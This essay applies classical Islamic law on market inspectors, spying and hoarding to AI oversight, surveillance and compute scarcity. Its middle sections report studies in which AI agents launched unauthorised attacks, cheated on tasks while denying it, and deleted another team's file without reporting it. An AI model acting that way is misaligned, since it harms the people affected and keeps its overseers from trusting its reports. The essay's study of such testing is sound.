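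Inspectors were more visible under the Mamluks. *Islamic Law in Action* (Stilt 2011) describes inspectors who patrolled Cairo and neighbouring Fustat and were as familiar a part of the law as judges. They took direction from the sultan as well as from legal doctrine. Stilt's dissertation, *The Muhtasib, Law, and Society in Early Mamluk Cairo and Fustat*, adds that they enforced the law whenever they came across a violation. This gave them wide discretion, because they could punish a trader before any judge had heard the case.

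Such power made the choice of inspector important, and rulers often chose badly. Al-Mawardi complained that they were giving the post to contemptible men. In tenth-century Baghdad, one man forged a document in the name of the prophet Daniel that helped a politician become vizier. The grateful vizier made him inspector at 100 dinars a month, and doubled his pay when he asked for more. Al-Maqrizi, himself an inspector in Cairo, listed the post among those that men could get only by bribery. An inspector who has paid for his post has a reason to recover the money from the traders he inspects. *Recognizing the Individual* (Stilt, 2006) finds that how a man obtained the office, and his ties to the ruling elite, affected how he used it.

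### Rebuking a ruler

Tughtakin, who ruled Damascus in the early twelfth century, once offered a learned man the job of inspector. The man told him to get off his mattress and remove his cushion, because both were silk, and to take off his gold ring. Islamic law forbids men to wear silk or gold. Tughtakin did so, and made the man inspector and put him in charge of the police as well.

Al-Ghazali tells similar stories about volunteers. An old man smashed a lute that a servant was taking to the caliph Harun al-Rashid's party, and Harun later offered him money. Another man seized the caliph al-Mahdi by his robe for pushing pilgrims away from the Kaaba, and al-Mahdi locked him up with a vicious horse, hoping it would injure him. Each ruler decided what would happen to his critic. The inspector was no better protected, since the ruler or his deputy had appointed him.

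Al-Ghazali held that nobody needs a ruler's permission to rebuke him, since a ruler who objects to a just rebuke commits another wrong. But he limited subjects to the first two steps, informing the ruler and warning him. Harsh words are allowed, and even praiseworthy, if the speaker alone will suffer for them, but force is forbidden because it would bring strife on everyone. The man who grabbed al-Mahdi's robe arguably broke this rule, but al-Ghazali plainly admired him.

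By inference, a government institute that found a dangerous fault in its own army's AI system could inform the minister and warn him. Unless the law gave it more power than al-Ghazali gave subjects, it would then have to rely on the minister to respond as Tughtakin did rather than as al-Mahdi did.

### Government and volunteer testers of AI

The closest thing to an appointed inspector of AI is a government testing body such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), though this comparison too is an inference. Like the muhtasib, its staff have a public duty and are paid a public salary. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, before its release, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. In simulated exercises, the model carried out attacks nobody had authorised more often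 than two earlier OpenAI models did.

AISI published this finding, and OpenAI released the model. The institute can warn about a model, but the British government set it up without legal power to make a company hand one over or to keep one off the market.

The volunteers include the company Gray Swan and the compilers of *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public list of cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of the 44 cases listed so far, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), most public data on model safety come from the developers' own tests. Volunteers are useful because they can check safety independently of the developers, as a shopper with her own scales can check a merchant's weights.

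Gray Swan is a business, so it should expect questions about conflicts of interest. It publishes an independence policy, which is a good start, but customers also need to know how much of its income comes from the companies it ranks.

### Short measure from an AI agent

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI agent gets a good score without doing the job properly. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models given cybersecurity tasks by AISI cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI classifies an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. It uses another AI model to read the record of each run, and treats its figures as minimums because this monitor can miss cases.

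Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has results for 20 models, and its test items are private so that developers can't train on them. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion.

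OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so a buyer can't judge a model by its developer. If these rates held in ordinary work, a firm that gave each agent 1,000 tasks would get about 8 dishonest results from the best and 628 from the worst. The rates may well not hold, because a test for cheating has to make cheating possible, and many real tasks offer no shortcut.

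Al-Ghazali's rules help to decide whom an inspector should blame, though applying them to AI is an inference. He held that only a human being can be the offender in hisba. People should stop a cow from trampling a field, but doing so isn't hisba. On this view the AI agent is more like the cow, and the inspector should deal with the company that sells the agent. Al-Ghazali would also stop a child from drinking wine, although the child commits no sin, so an inspector could stop the sale of an agent that cheats too often without first proving that the company meant to cheat anyone. If the company knew about the cheating and advertised the agent as reliable, it would also be hiding a defect from buyers, like a merchant who covers damp grain with dry.

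Gray Swan can't stop a sale, but its scores can help a hospital choose the agent that cheats less, and a developer with a bad score may fix its model before customers leave. This works best when the buyer is also the one harmed by the cheating. The team that lost its file may not have chosen the agent, and a buyer who cares mostly about price may accept an agent that cheats if it is cheap enough.

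Al-Mawardi's rule that the inspector must respond to complaints suggests how the two kinds of tester could work together. Suppose a volunteer publishes evidence that an agent cheats in more than half of its runs. The law could require the government's inspector to repeat the test within 30 days and, if the result is confirmed, to order a warning label or suspend sales until the company fixes the fault. This would keep the inspector from ignoring bad results without giving volunteers the power to punish.

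Recent writers have made little use of hisba for AI models themselves. The closest proposal, Mohd Arshad and Nursyamsiah's *Digital Hisbah* (2026), covers the wider digital economy, including online fraud, false information and privacy. It divides supervision between the state, private companies and civil society, which makes it harder for the state to use supervision for censorship or for companies to capture it. Al-Mawardi's inspector lacked this check, since he answered mainly to the ruler. But companies would supervise a market in which they also sell, as the bakers' arif did. It would be safer to let them supply expertise and leave the penalties to somebody else.

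### Policing morals and dissent

Many people know hisba mainly from religious police. The Taliban's morality law of 2024 requires women to cover their faces in public and lets its enforcers, called muhtasibs, detain people for up to three days. Volunteers have done harm too. In Egypt, Islamist lawyers brought a hisba case against Nasr Abu Zayd, a scholar of the Qur'an whose writings they considered heretical. In 1995 a court declared him an apostate and ordered his separation from his wife, although neither had asked for a divorce. The couple moved to the Netherlands.

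Al-Shayzari's inspector banned musical instruments, kept men and women apart and enforced discriminatory rules on non-Muslims, so defenders of hisba can't dismiss all such policing as a modern distortion. But the record of the early market officials suggests that inspectors can check weights and measures without policing morals. An AI inspector would need to do only the equivalent of that older work.

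Al-Ghazali set two further limits that would help. The act must be apparent without prying and wrong beyond reasonable dispute. A follower of one school of law may not rebuke someone for eating lizard if that person's school allows it. By the same reasoning, an AI inspector could act against an agent that deletes other people's files, but should not act against a chatbot because its answers about taxation annoy the government. Gray Swan also tests models for ideological bias, according to InternetUA. Such testing is reasonable for a volunteer who can only publish, but it would be dangerous in a government body that can suspend sales.

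These limits didn't restrain the classical inspector very well, because he usually decided for himself what was beyond dispute and punished people on the spot. Removing some of the enforcers' powers works better. In 2016 the Saudi government barred its religious police from chasing or arresting people and told them to report suspects to the ordinary police. In 1996 Egypt changed its law so that only the public prosecutor could bring hisba cases like the one against Abu Zayd, which helps only if the prosecutor is more restrained than the private individuals who used to bring them.

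An AI inspector needs some power to suspend a model before appeals are finished, because appeals can take years and people would be unprotected in the meantime. The law could let the inspector suspend a model for two weeks on the basis of published test results and require a judge to approve any extension. The government shouldn't be able to dismiss that judge, just as it shouldn't be able to dismiss the judges of a grievance court for AI.

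## The ban on spying and what rulers may watch

An inspector who acts only on what he can see without prying will miss much wrongdoing. Jurists accepted this because Qur'an 49:12 tells believers to avoid much suspicion, not to spy on one another (*tajassus*), and not to speak ill of each other behind their backs. The order of the commands makes sense, since a man who suspects his neighbour is tempted to spy on him and then tell people what he saw.

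Other verses protect the home. Qur'an 24:27–28 tells believers not to enter someone else's house until they have asked permission and greeted the people inside, and to go away if told to. Qur'an 2:189 tells them to enter houses by the door.

These verses address believers in general, but a hadith in Abu Dawud's collection applies more directly to rulers. Mu'awiya, who later became caliph, reported hearing the Prophet say that anyone who searches out people's faults will corrupt them, or come close to it. Another hadith in the same collection says that a ruler who looks for reasons to suspect his people will corrupt them.

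### Umar and the wall

The caliph Umar used to patrol Medina at night. In al-Ghazali's version of the best-known story about these patrols, Umar climbed the wall of a house, found the owner in a disgraceful state and rebuked him. The owner answered that he had sinned once but Umar had sinned three times, by spying, coming in over the roof, and entering without a greeting. Umar left. Stilt and Mottahedeh (2010) report in *Public and Private as Viewed through the Work of the Muhtasib* that almost every manual for market inspectors repeats the story.

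In al-Mawardi's version, Umar found a group of people drinking and lighting fires in huts, both of which he had forbidden. They replied that God had forbidden him to spy and to enter without permission. Umar said their two wrongs were matched by two of his own, and left.

The best-supported version of the story doesn't mention a wall. Abd al-Rahman ibn Awf said that he and Umar were on patrol when they heard loud voices behind a door. Umar knew whose house it was, said the people inside were drinking wine, and asked Abd al-Rahman what he thought. Abd al-Rahman said he thought they had just done what God forbade by spying. Umar turned away. Abu Amina Elias' *Umar on Spying* (2013) traces this report to al-Hakim's collection and grades it as sound.

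In another version, Umar walks in on an old man who has wine in front of him and a woman singing to him. The old man tells him that spying is worse. Umar leaves in tears, worried that the man had been hiding this from his family and would now carry on because the caliph had seen him. Later he whispers to the man that he has told nobody, not even the companion who was with him that night. The man whispers back that he has stopped. The chain of transmission in Hadith Answers goes back only to al-Suddi, who died about a century after Umar. IslamWeb's *This narration about ‘Umar, may Allaah be pleased with him* (2007) rejects yet another version, in which Umar climbs into a singing woman's house.

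Some Shi'i writers use such reports against Umar. Shia Vault's *Al Nass Wal Ijtihad* uses the story of the wall as evidence that he found spying useful and made a habit of it. *Hadith Al-Qadha, An Age Of Jungle Justice V* cites an early report that he burned the house of a man he had already flogged over wine, after finding wine there. That report doesn't explain how he found the wine, but it fits badly with the idea that he had learned to leave people's homes alone. The stories are therefore better evidence of what later jurists thought a ruler should do than of what Umar did.

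### Open wrongs, hidden wrongs and planned killings

Al-Ghazali let an inspector enter a house if he could hear forbidden music or drunken shouting from the street. Al-Mawardi said that an inspector who heard music should object from outside without entering, because only the noise was public.

People keep some of this privacy when they go out. Al-Ghazali wouldn't let an inspector search a man just because he is a heavy drinker leaving the wine sellers' quarter with something under his cloak. The inspector may search him if the outline of a flagon shows through the cloth.

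Al-Mawardi made an exception for irreversible harm. If someone trustworthy reports that a man has taken another man somewhere private to kill him, the inspector may spy and search, because it would be too late to act once the killing became known. The inspector may not do this for lesser wrongs such as drinking, and al-Mawardi told the story of the huts when discussing this limit. Ibn al-Ukhuwwa (d. 1329) included the exception in his manual for inspectors in Egypt.

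Both men also gave fornication as an example, which shows how broad the exception can be. A government that thinks immorality does permanent damage could use it to search any bedroom. For AI, it would be safer to limit the exception to death and serious injury.

Al-Mawardi let volunteers use the exception too. He cited as precedent the case of four men who burst in on al-Mughira, the governor of Basra, and accused him of adultery. Umar didn't blame them for going in, but the law required four witnesses and one of the men wavered, so Umar had the other three flogged for slander. Ibn al-Ukhuwwa, by contrast, barred people from looking into a neighbour's house and made no exception.

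By inference, these rules give a test for any search by someone in power, with the questions in this order:

1. Before the search began, was there a sign that pointed to a particular person or place?
2. Is the harm grave?
3. Would it be impossible to undo?
4. Does the search go no further than that danger requires?

If a search fails one question, the next isn't considered. The order matters because any government can describe a grave and permanent harm, and considering the harm first would justify looking for signs of it everywhere.

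### The case for a freer hand

Allehbi (2023), in *Mirrors for Criminal Magistrates*, notes that al-Mawardi was among those who justified using force on suspects with bad reputations because thieves often work at night, when there are no witnesses. Al-Mawardi allowed governors and police chiefs, but not ordinary judges, to use such force.

Ibn Taymiyya and his student Ibn al-Qayyim went further and gave circumstantial evidence much more weight in court. This can be harmless, as in Ibn al-Qayyim's example of Joseph's shirt, which was torn from behind and so showed that he had been running away from his master's wife. But Johansen argues in *Signs as Evidence* (2002) that they also defined court procedure in a way that made judicial torture legal.

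According to IslamWeb's *Punishing suspects*, Ibn Taymiyya held that a suspect known for wickedness should be confined until the facts were clear, and that officials could beat him. He cited the Prophet's order about a man who had hidden his property. According to IslamWeb's *Torturing a person to extract information*, some other scholars let the ruler, but not the judge, order such beatings, while others allowed prison but no beating. Reza's *Torture and Islamic Law* (2007) describes a range of doctrines and considers how far officials' practice helped determine what counted as Islamic law.

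Lange (2020), in *Torture and Public Executions in the Islamic Middle Period (11th-15th Centuries)*, argues that government within the bounds of Islamic law, the idea in the title of Ibn Taymiyya's treatise, probably did more in the long run to undermine the law than to restrain rulers. This should worry anyone who wants to use Ibn Taymiyya's theory to restrain the powerful.

The police had never waited for the jurists' permission to spy. Allehbi describes an anonymous handbook from tenth-century Baghdad whose chapter on policing never mentions a judge or a jurist. Watchmen looked into what the people of each quarter did for a living and reported anything suspicious, by day or night, to a captain, who passed it up through the district commander to the police chief's deputies. Spies, gatekeepers and informants of both sexes supplied more information. The handbook's author particularly valued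 reformed criminals as informants, though the historian al-Mas'udi says they kept committing crimes.

Ibn Taymiyya's rule about beatings governs how hard officials may press someone they already suspect of a crime. It doesn't let them search a whole city for suspects. But he treated a bad reputation as a reason to use force, while al-Ghazali wouldn't even let an inspector look under a known drinker's cloak. AI makes this disagreement more important because it can score everyone in a country on something like reputation. Al-Ghazali's answer is better for the first question of the test, since otherwise a high enough score would count as a sign.

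### Watching everyone in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and picks out people for officials to investigate. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that officials used with the platform. It found that people could attract suspicion by, for example, using too much electricity or avoiding the front door.

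A leaked bulletin, published that year by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, covers one week in June 2017. The platform identified 24,412 suspicious people in the south of the region. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to what the government calls education and training, and detained another 706 as criminal suspects.

The Chinese government says its policies there prevent terrorism. That danger is real, and a planned bombing would pass the second and third questions. The platform fails the first, because in most cases nobody had reported these people for anything. It searches everyone to find suspects. It also fails the fourth, because the electricity bills it examines have little to do with bombings.

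Newer AI could make such systems cheaper to build. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned a ChatGPT user who was probably connected to a Chinese government body. The user had asked for help with a proposal for a tool that would check the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people against police records. OpenAI learned of this by examining the user's requests.

Under the classical rule, an official who notices which door a man uses hasn't pried, because anyone in the street can see it. A watchman in Baghdad could remember such things about a few dozen households, but an official with a computer can store them for millions of people and combine them to work out who prays at home. This exposes a weakness in the rule, because the jurists had no category for open facts that reveal a hidden one when combined. Amodei made a similar point about American law when Anthropic refused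 to allow mass surveillance. The hadith about searching out faults helps more here than the story of the wall, because a ruler can search out faults without entering anyone's house.

### A warrant for one danger

Suppose a woman tells the police that her brother has bought chemicals and plans to attack a railway station. They find her credible, and a judge lets them search his messages for two weeks. An AI system searches 40,000 messages and shows the officers the 12 that mention the chemicals or the station.

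*Privacy and Confidentiality in Islam* extends the ban on spying to wiretaps and private correspondence, so this search would be wrong without the sister's report, but passes all four questions with it. Using the AI may also make the search narrower, since an officer searching by hand would have read the brother's love letters too.

The search might also turn up a message about tax fraud. Stilt and Mottahedeh find no classical rule against using evidence that an official gets by mistake but in good faith. An inspector who hears music, enters the wrong house and finds a quiet drinking party must still punish the drinkers. Umar, by contrast, did not punish the drinkers he found. His example is the better one for AI, because a system that reads 40,000 messages will nearly always find evidence of some offence. If the police could use all of it, they would have a reason to allege a bomb whenever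 they wanted to look for tax fraud. The warrant should forbid them to use anything they find by accident, unless it shows another danger of the same kind.

Then the brother disappears, and the police program the cameras at the station to look for his face. About 100,000 people pass through each day. If the system wrongly matches one face in 10,000, officers will stop ten innocent people a day. Those stops are a nuisance, but faces in a station are open to view, and the police are still searching for one man. If they keep the other faces in case they need them later, they are moving toward a system like the one in Xinjiang.

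### A company that scans conversations

OpenAI said in August 2025 that when it detects users who are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team of reviewers. The reviewers can ban an account. If they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company may tell the police.

The second and third questions cause no trouble here, but the first does, because software has to check many harmless conversations to find a dangerous one. The company could answer that it hasn't climbed any wall, because the user typed the words into its system and the model had to process them to reply. On this view, a man who asks a chatbot how to poison his wife is like the drunkard whose shouting reaches the street.

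This is a fair defence of checking messages as they arrive, but a poor one for searching years of old conversations for people who fit a profile. Most users also think of a chat as private, and few have read the terms that say otherwise.

Alshech (2004), in *Do Not Enter Houses Other Than Your Own*, finds that most scholars in the first two centuries of Islam protected privacy only where someone had also infringed property rights, and that later scholars developed the idea of privacy further. By inference, a company that searches its own servers does the user no wrong on the early view, but might on a broader one. The doctrine of trusts also suggests that it might, because a neighbour who looks after a locked box isn't allowed to open it.

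Whether a company may use al-Mawardi's exception depends on whether it is more like his volunteers or like Ibn al-Ukhuwwa's neighbour. The company seems closer to the volunteers, because it has been told something and can't simply ignore it. But the volunteers were flogged when their accusation failed, while a company that sends the police to the wrong house usually faces no penalty.

Such mistakes would be common. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them involve a real plan to attack someone. Its software catches 90 of these and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the rest. Reviewers then read about 1,090 conversations a day, and roughly eleven of every twelve are harmless. That may be acceptable if the reviewers are careful and forget what they read, but not if all 1,090 conversations go straight to the police. The company should also compensate anyone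 it reports carelessly, by inference from the rules on negligent trustees.

Caution can also do harm. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account the previous June over conversations about violence. Staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided that it saw no imminent and credible threat. Al-Mawardi's example also involves an imminent killing, so his rule might have led to the same decision. But by June there was a sign pointing to one person, so the test would have allowed a closer look at that user. This seems better than having to choose between closing the account and calling the police.

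### If only a machine looks

In all three cases, software scans far more material than any person looks at. If it scans a million conversations, flags none and deletes its results, it isn't clear that anyone has spied. The classical jurists couldn't have considered this question.

Whether a search is wrong when nobody reads the results depends partly on why spying is wrong. *The Islamic and Western Cultures and Values of Privacy* (2019) argues that privacy in Islamic law is mainly about reputation, while in American law it is about self-determination and limited government. If reputation is what matters, such a search does no harm, because nobody learns anything from it.

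The hadith about corrupting people suggests a different answer. People who know that a machine checks every message may write as if an official were reading each one, with good reason, since a person will read whatever the machine flags. The government or company can also change what the machine looks for without the user knowing.

The old man's story weakly supports the same conclusion, since its chain of transmission is so weak. Umar told nobody what he had seen, so the man's reputation was safe, but Umar still thought he needed God's forgiveness. However, Umar had seen the wine himself. On al-Ghazali's view of offenders, the software can't commit the sin of spying, though the people who run it might. A jurist would have to decide whether setting a machine to look is the same as looking.

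## Hoarding, monopoly and the control of AI

A merchant who locks up his grain during a famine can do great harm. He owns the grain and does not hold it in trust for anyone, yet jurists would have made him sell it. The ban on hoarding (*ihtikar*) could therefore be useful against an AI company that defends its conduct by saying it owns its chips and models.

### When keeping goods becomes hoarding

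The Qur'an doesn't mention hoarding directly. The ban rests on hadith, above all one in which the Prophet says that only a wrongdoer hoards. Ma'mar, who passed it on, and Sa'id ibn al-Musayyab, who heard it from him, both held goods back until the price rose. Hadith Unlocked's *Regarding The Prohibition Of Hoarding* reports that when someone pointed this out, Sa'id replied only that Ma'mar had done it too. Amrayn's *What Has Been Related About Hoarding* adds that Sa'id kept goods like oil and camel fodder. Unless both men ignored a saying they were teaching, they must have thought it didn't cover everything a merchant might store.

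Jurists agreed that it had limits and argued about where they were. Çayıroğlu (2015), in *İslâm Hukukuna Göre İhtikâr Yasağı*, compares their definitions. A strict jurist would have wanted to know four things:

1. Did the holder buy the goods, rather than produce or import them?
2. Do people need them at a time when they are scarce?
3. Is he keeping them back to sell at a higher price?
4. Does this harm the public?

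Jurists set different conditions for hoarding. Ibn Qudama required that the holder had bought the goods, that they were staple food, and that people suffered. Shafi'is usually added that he had bought them when prices were already high, while most others pictured a merchant who buys cheaply and waits for prices to rise. Ibn Abidin, a later Hanafi, included forty days of storage in his definition. Al-Kasani thought the length of time made no difference, and his definition doesn't mention the merchant's motive.

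Al-Kasani also explained why an owner can do wrong by keeping his own property. In his view, the people of a town have a claim on the goods for sale there. If a merchant refuses to sell when they badly need the goods, he withholds something due to them, which is an injustice. This reasoning resembles the language of trusts, although al-Kasani didn't call the merchant a trustee.

The caliph Umar gave the classic statement of the first condition. *Business Transactions*, a chapter of Malik's *Muwatta*, reports that he forbade men with spare gold to buy up provisions that had reached the town and hoard them, but called anyone who struggled through summer and winter to bring goods from elsewhere "the guest of Umar", free to sell or keep what he liked. Most jurists also exempt the importer, as long as he causes no harm, according to Islamweb's *Prophetic prohibition against economic monopolies*.

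The third condition protects people who store things for good reasons. A family may keep enough for itself. Joseph stored part of Egypt's harvest for seven years, and Çayıroğlu points out that nobody calls him a hoarder, because he was saving the country from famine.

Some pious merchants held themselves to more than the law required. In a story from al-Ghazali, a man in Wasit sends a shipload of wheat to Basra and tells his agent to sell it on the day it arrives. Wheat is cheap that day, so other merchants advise the agent to wait a week, and he makes several times the profit. The owner writes back, furious, and orders him to give all the money to the poor of Basra. He hopes only to escape the sin and expects no reward. By Umar's rule, the owner had probably done nothing wrong, since he had brought the wheat from another town.

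### Only food, or anything people need

The main dispute was over which goods the ban covers, and it decides whether the ban can reach AI at all.

| Jurists | Goods the ban covers |
|---|---|
| Abu Hanifa and his student Muhammad al-Shaybani | Food for people and animals |
| Abu Yusuf, Abu Hanifa's other leading student | Anything whose withholding harms the public, including clothes, gold and silver |
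| Malik | Anything whose withholding harms the public, including leather, cotton, wool and saffron |
| Most Shafi'is | Food |
| Ibn Qudama (Hanbali) | Staple food, but not honey, olive oil or fodder |
| Early Shi'i reports | In one, wheat, barley, dates, raisins and cooking butter |

Jurists who interpreted the ban on hoarding narrowly relied on hadith that mention food. Those who interpreted it broadly answered that other hadith ban hoarding in general, and that food was only the most common example.

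The two sides were closer than the table suggests. The Shafi'i jurist al-Nawawi allowed people to store other goods because he thought this didn't harm anyone, which is a claim about markets that can be false. Another Shafi'i, Ibn Hajar al-Haytami, made an exception for cases of necessity. The Maliki jurist Ibn Rushd, grandfather of the philosopher Averroes, wrote that everyone agreed nobody may hoard "food or anything else" when it harms people. He overstated the agreement, but if harm is the reason for the ban, it is hard to explain why the ban should stop at food.

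Çayıroğlu accepts the wide view and names fuel, health, transport, communications and energy as sectors where hoarding would hurt people today. He also cites the Turkish scholar Celal Yeniçeri, who thinks the older jurists simply described what merchants hoarded in their own time. In the Ottoman Empire, speculators later moved on to sable furs and then tulips. A Jordanian fatwa, Aliftaa.jo's *Islam Prohibits Hoarding every Product Needed by Society* (2024), also follows Malik and Abu Yusuf, though the man who asked for it traded in food.

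Shi'i opinion has also moved towards a wider ban on hoarding. Thaqalayn's *Al-Kāfi* contains the report listing five foods, but the nineteenth-century jurist al-Najafi extended the ban to whatever people need. The Muslim Vibe's *Al-Ihtikar* quotes a later scholar, Muhammad Jawad Mughniyya, who mocked colleagues for protecting dates and raisins while letting someone monopolise oil, electricity and weapons. The wider view is the better one, and the ban can be applied to AI companies only under that view.

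### Making a hoarder sell

Suppose a town has 1,000 sacks of wheat, which sell for 10 dirhams each. A merchant buys 600 and locks them up, and the price of the rest rises to 25. The market inspector or a judge can order him to sell everything beyond a year's supply for his family.

Jurists disagreed about the price a hoarder should charge when made to sell. Al-Shaybani held that the judge should tell the hoarder to "sell as other people sell", without naming a figure. He could then charge 25 dirhams on the first morning, which seems to reward him, but the price should fall back towards 10 as his 600 sacks reach the market. A minority let the government set a reasonable price from the start. This helps the first buyers, but the official setting the price has to know whether 10 dirhams is still reasonable after a bad harvest.

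Kamali, in *Tas'ir (Price Control) in Islamic Law*, finds that most jurists rejected price control in principle. When prices rose in Medina, people asked the Prophet to set them. He answered that God controls prices, and that he hoped to meet God without anyone having a claim against him over life or property. Most jurists took this to mean that setting a price wrongs the seller, who has a right to trade by consent.

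Ibn Taymiyya thought the Prophet was responding to conditions in Medina, where traders brought most of the food from elsewhere and there was no separate class of sellers to restrain. He argued from another hadith, about a slave with two owners. If one owner frees his share and can afford the rest, he must buy out the other at a fair valuation, and the other must accept. Ibn Taymiyya reasoned that if the law can force a sale at a fair price for one man's freedom, it can do so for the needs of a whole town.

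He allowed price control when merchants agreed among themselves to sell only to certain people, or when buyers made a similar pact. In his treatise on hisba, he went further and thought the ruler had to hold sellers to a fair price where only certain people may sell a product, because their customers can't go to anyone else.

In practice the two sides' positions were fairly close. According to Kamali, even al-Shafi'i, the firmest opponent of price control, accepted it when prices were exorbitant or the poor urgently needed food. The Hanafi jurist al-Zayla'i described an exorbitant price as roughly double the usual one, and wanted officials to consult people who knew the market before acting. Al-Baji, a Maliki, warned that a price that allowed no profit would leave the market short of goods. *The changing meaning of just price* (Ağır Seven, 2025) argues that the Ottoman Hanafis' idea of a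 just price came less from a uniquely Islamic economics than from the practical ethics of running markets. If so, a modern regulator could adopt much of it without sharing their theology.

### Water, pasture, fire and a source of salt

Nobody may keep certain things for himself. In a hadith in Abu Dawud's collection, the Prophet says that Muslims share water, pasture and fire. Jurists set reasonable limits on this. The river belongs to everyone, but a woman who fills a jar from it owns the water in the jar. A neighbour may light his lamp from her fire, but he can't take her firewood.

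Abyad ibn Hammal, who came from Yemen, asked the Prophet for a source of salt at Ma'rib, and the Prophet granted it to him. After Abyad left, a man who was present said that the Prophet had given away something like water that never runs dry. The Prophet then took back the grant. In Ibn Majah's version, Abyad agreed to return the salt on condition that it count as his gift to charity, and the Prophet gave him land and palm trees instead.

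Al-Mawardi concluded from this story that a ruler may not grant anyone minerals that lie in the open, such as salt and pitch, because people can simply collect them. Jurists disagreed about whether a ruler may grant gold and iron, which someone has to dig out and refine at great expense.

By this test, compute is more like gold than salt. The American companies that own most of it paid for the chips and the buildings, and a passer-by can't simply take a share. A trained model takes even more work. Public records are a closer parallel to the salt of Ma'rib. A ministry might give one company the exclusive right to train models on seventy years of weather records, then learn that every farmer's forecasting service needs them. By inference, the ministry should take the grant back, though it might compensate the company as the Prophet compensated Abyad.

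Fire is the most interesting of the three for AI, because lighting a second lamp from the first doesn't dim it. A company can likewise share a model's weights and still have them. But running the model takes chips and electricity, which are more like the firewood. The hadith might at most support sharing what a company knows, and it gives nobody a right to free answers from the model. The analogy is weak, since the company spent an enormous amount of money to make the model.

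### Hoarding something that never runs out

Data has the same property, which is a problem for the most direct attempt to update the ban on hoarding. *Digital Platform Data And Algorithm Control In Competition And Islamic Law Perspective* (Putri and Wibowo, 2026) proposes the term "digital ihtikar" for dominant platforms' control of data, algorithms and digital infrastructure in ways that keep others out of the market. For example, a shopping site might use its rankings to push its own delivery service, and the smaller firms that lose business would struggle to prove it because the algorithm is secret.

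Putri and Wibowo admit that many people can use data at once without using it up, so collecting it doesn't create scarcity as hoarding grain does. They say the two practices are similar in their effects on competitors. They also say that Indonesia's competition authority couldn't enforce the concept of digital ihtikar directly, and offer the concept as a guide for reforming a 1999 law.

This is sensible, but it gives up most of what makes the old rule useful. If only the effects matter, "hoarding" becomes another word for monopoly, which modern competition law already has more precise tools to address. The old rule's remedy was simple: open the store and sell. A regulator could do something fairly similar by ordering a platform to license its data to rivals at a fair price. It couldn't do the same with a customer's private messages, which aren't the platform's to sell.

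Nashwan (2025), in *Data Endowment as a Digital Waqf*, starts from the endowment instead, and would treat data for AI as something set aside for good purposes. This suits owners who want to give their data away, but it doesn't help against a company that wants to keep its data.

### The memory shortage

Memory chips are at least scarce in the ordinary sense. AI data centres need huge numbers of them, and so do phones and computers. According to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026), the market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average phone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025. Makers sold 533 million phones for less than $200 in 2025, and IDC forecasts that this will fall to about 180 million in 2027.

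None of the jurists above wrote about such a market, so their conditions apply to it only by inference. A jurist who limits the ban to food would not apply it here. On the wide view, the harm is real and falls mostly on people who can't afford a more expensive phone. Ibn Khaldun thought that people buy things other than food only out of taste and desire, so they can always go without them. That might once have been true of phones, but it isn't true for someone who needs one to get paid or to reach a doctor.

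The AI companies and their suppliers of computing power bought the memory, so they can't claim to have produced it. They also bought much of it when it was already scarce, which meets even the Shafi'i condition. But most of them are using it in machines they run, rather than keeping it back to sell later. Similarly, a confectioner who buys half the town's flour for wedding cakes isn't a hoarder, even though he raises the price of bread and people may reasonably resent him.

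An ordinary supply agreement isn't ihtikar (hoarding), even if the ban covers more than food. On that wider view, a trader who fills a warehouse with computer memory and waits for the price to rise is clearly hoarding. A pact among memory makers to supply only AI companies would also differ from an ordinary supply agreement, because Ibn Taymiyya named that kind of pact as a reason to control prices.

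The hardest case is a company that buys memory it can't use. Suppose it receives a million modules but has electricity for only 600,000, and keeps the other 400,000 in boxes for a year so that a rival can't have them. It never means to sell them, so a definition of hoarding that requires waiting for a higher price doesn't cover it. Al-Kasani's definition has no such requirement, and a judge who combined it with Abu Yusuf's view of which goods can be hoarded could order the company to sell the 400,000. This seems right, because phone makers lose those modules whatever the company's motive is.

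The case for controlling the price is weaker. A rise of 29% is well short of al-Zayla'i's doubling, though the price of memory itself may have risen much more than that of the phones that contain it. Al-Baji's warning also applies, since high prices persuade manufacturers to build new factories.

*Hoarding*, a collection of mostly Shi'i reports, includes a saying from the imam Ja'far al-Sadiq that God sent lice to infest grain because kings would otherwise have hoarded it like gold and silver. Stored chips similarly lose value as newer ones come out. This is weak protection against hoarding during a shortage, when people will buy even last year's memory chips.

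### A company that keeps its own model

A laboratory that trains a powerful model and uses it only in-house isn't a hoarder under Ibn Qudama's first condition, because it didn't buy what it is holding back. Al-Marghinani gave a good reason for this in the *Hidaya*. A farmer could have left his field unsown, so the public has no claim on his crop and he may leave it unsold. The laboratory can make the same argument, since nobody could have made it train the model.

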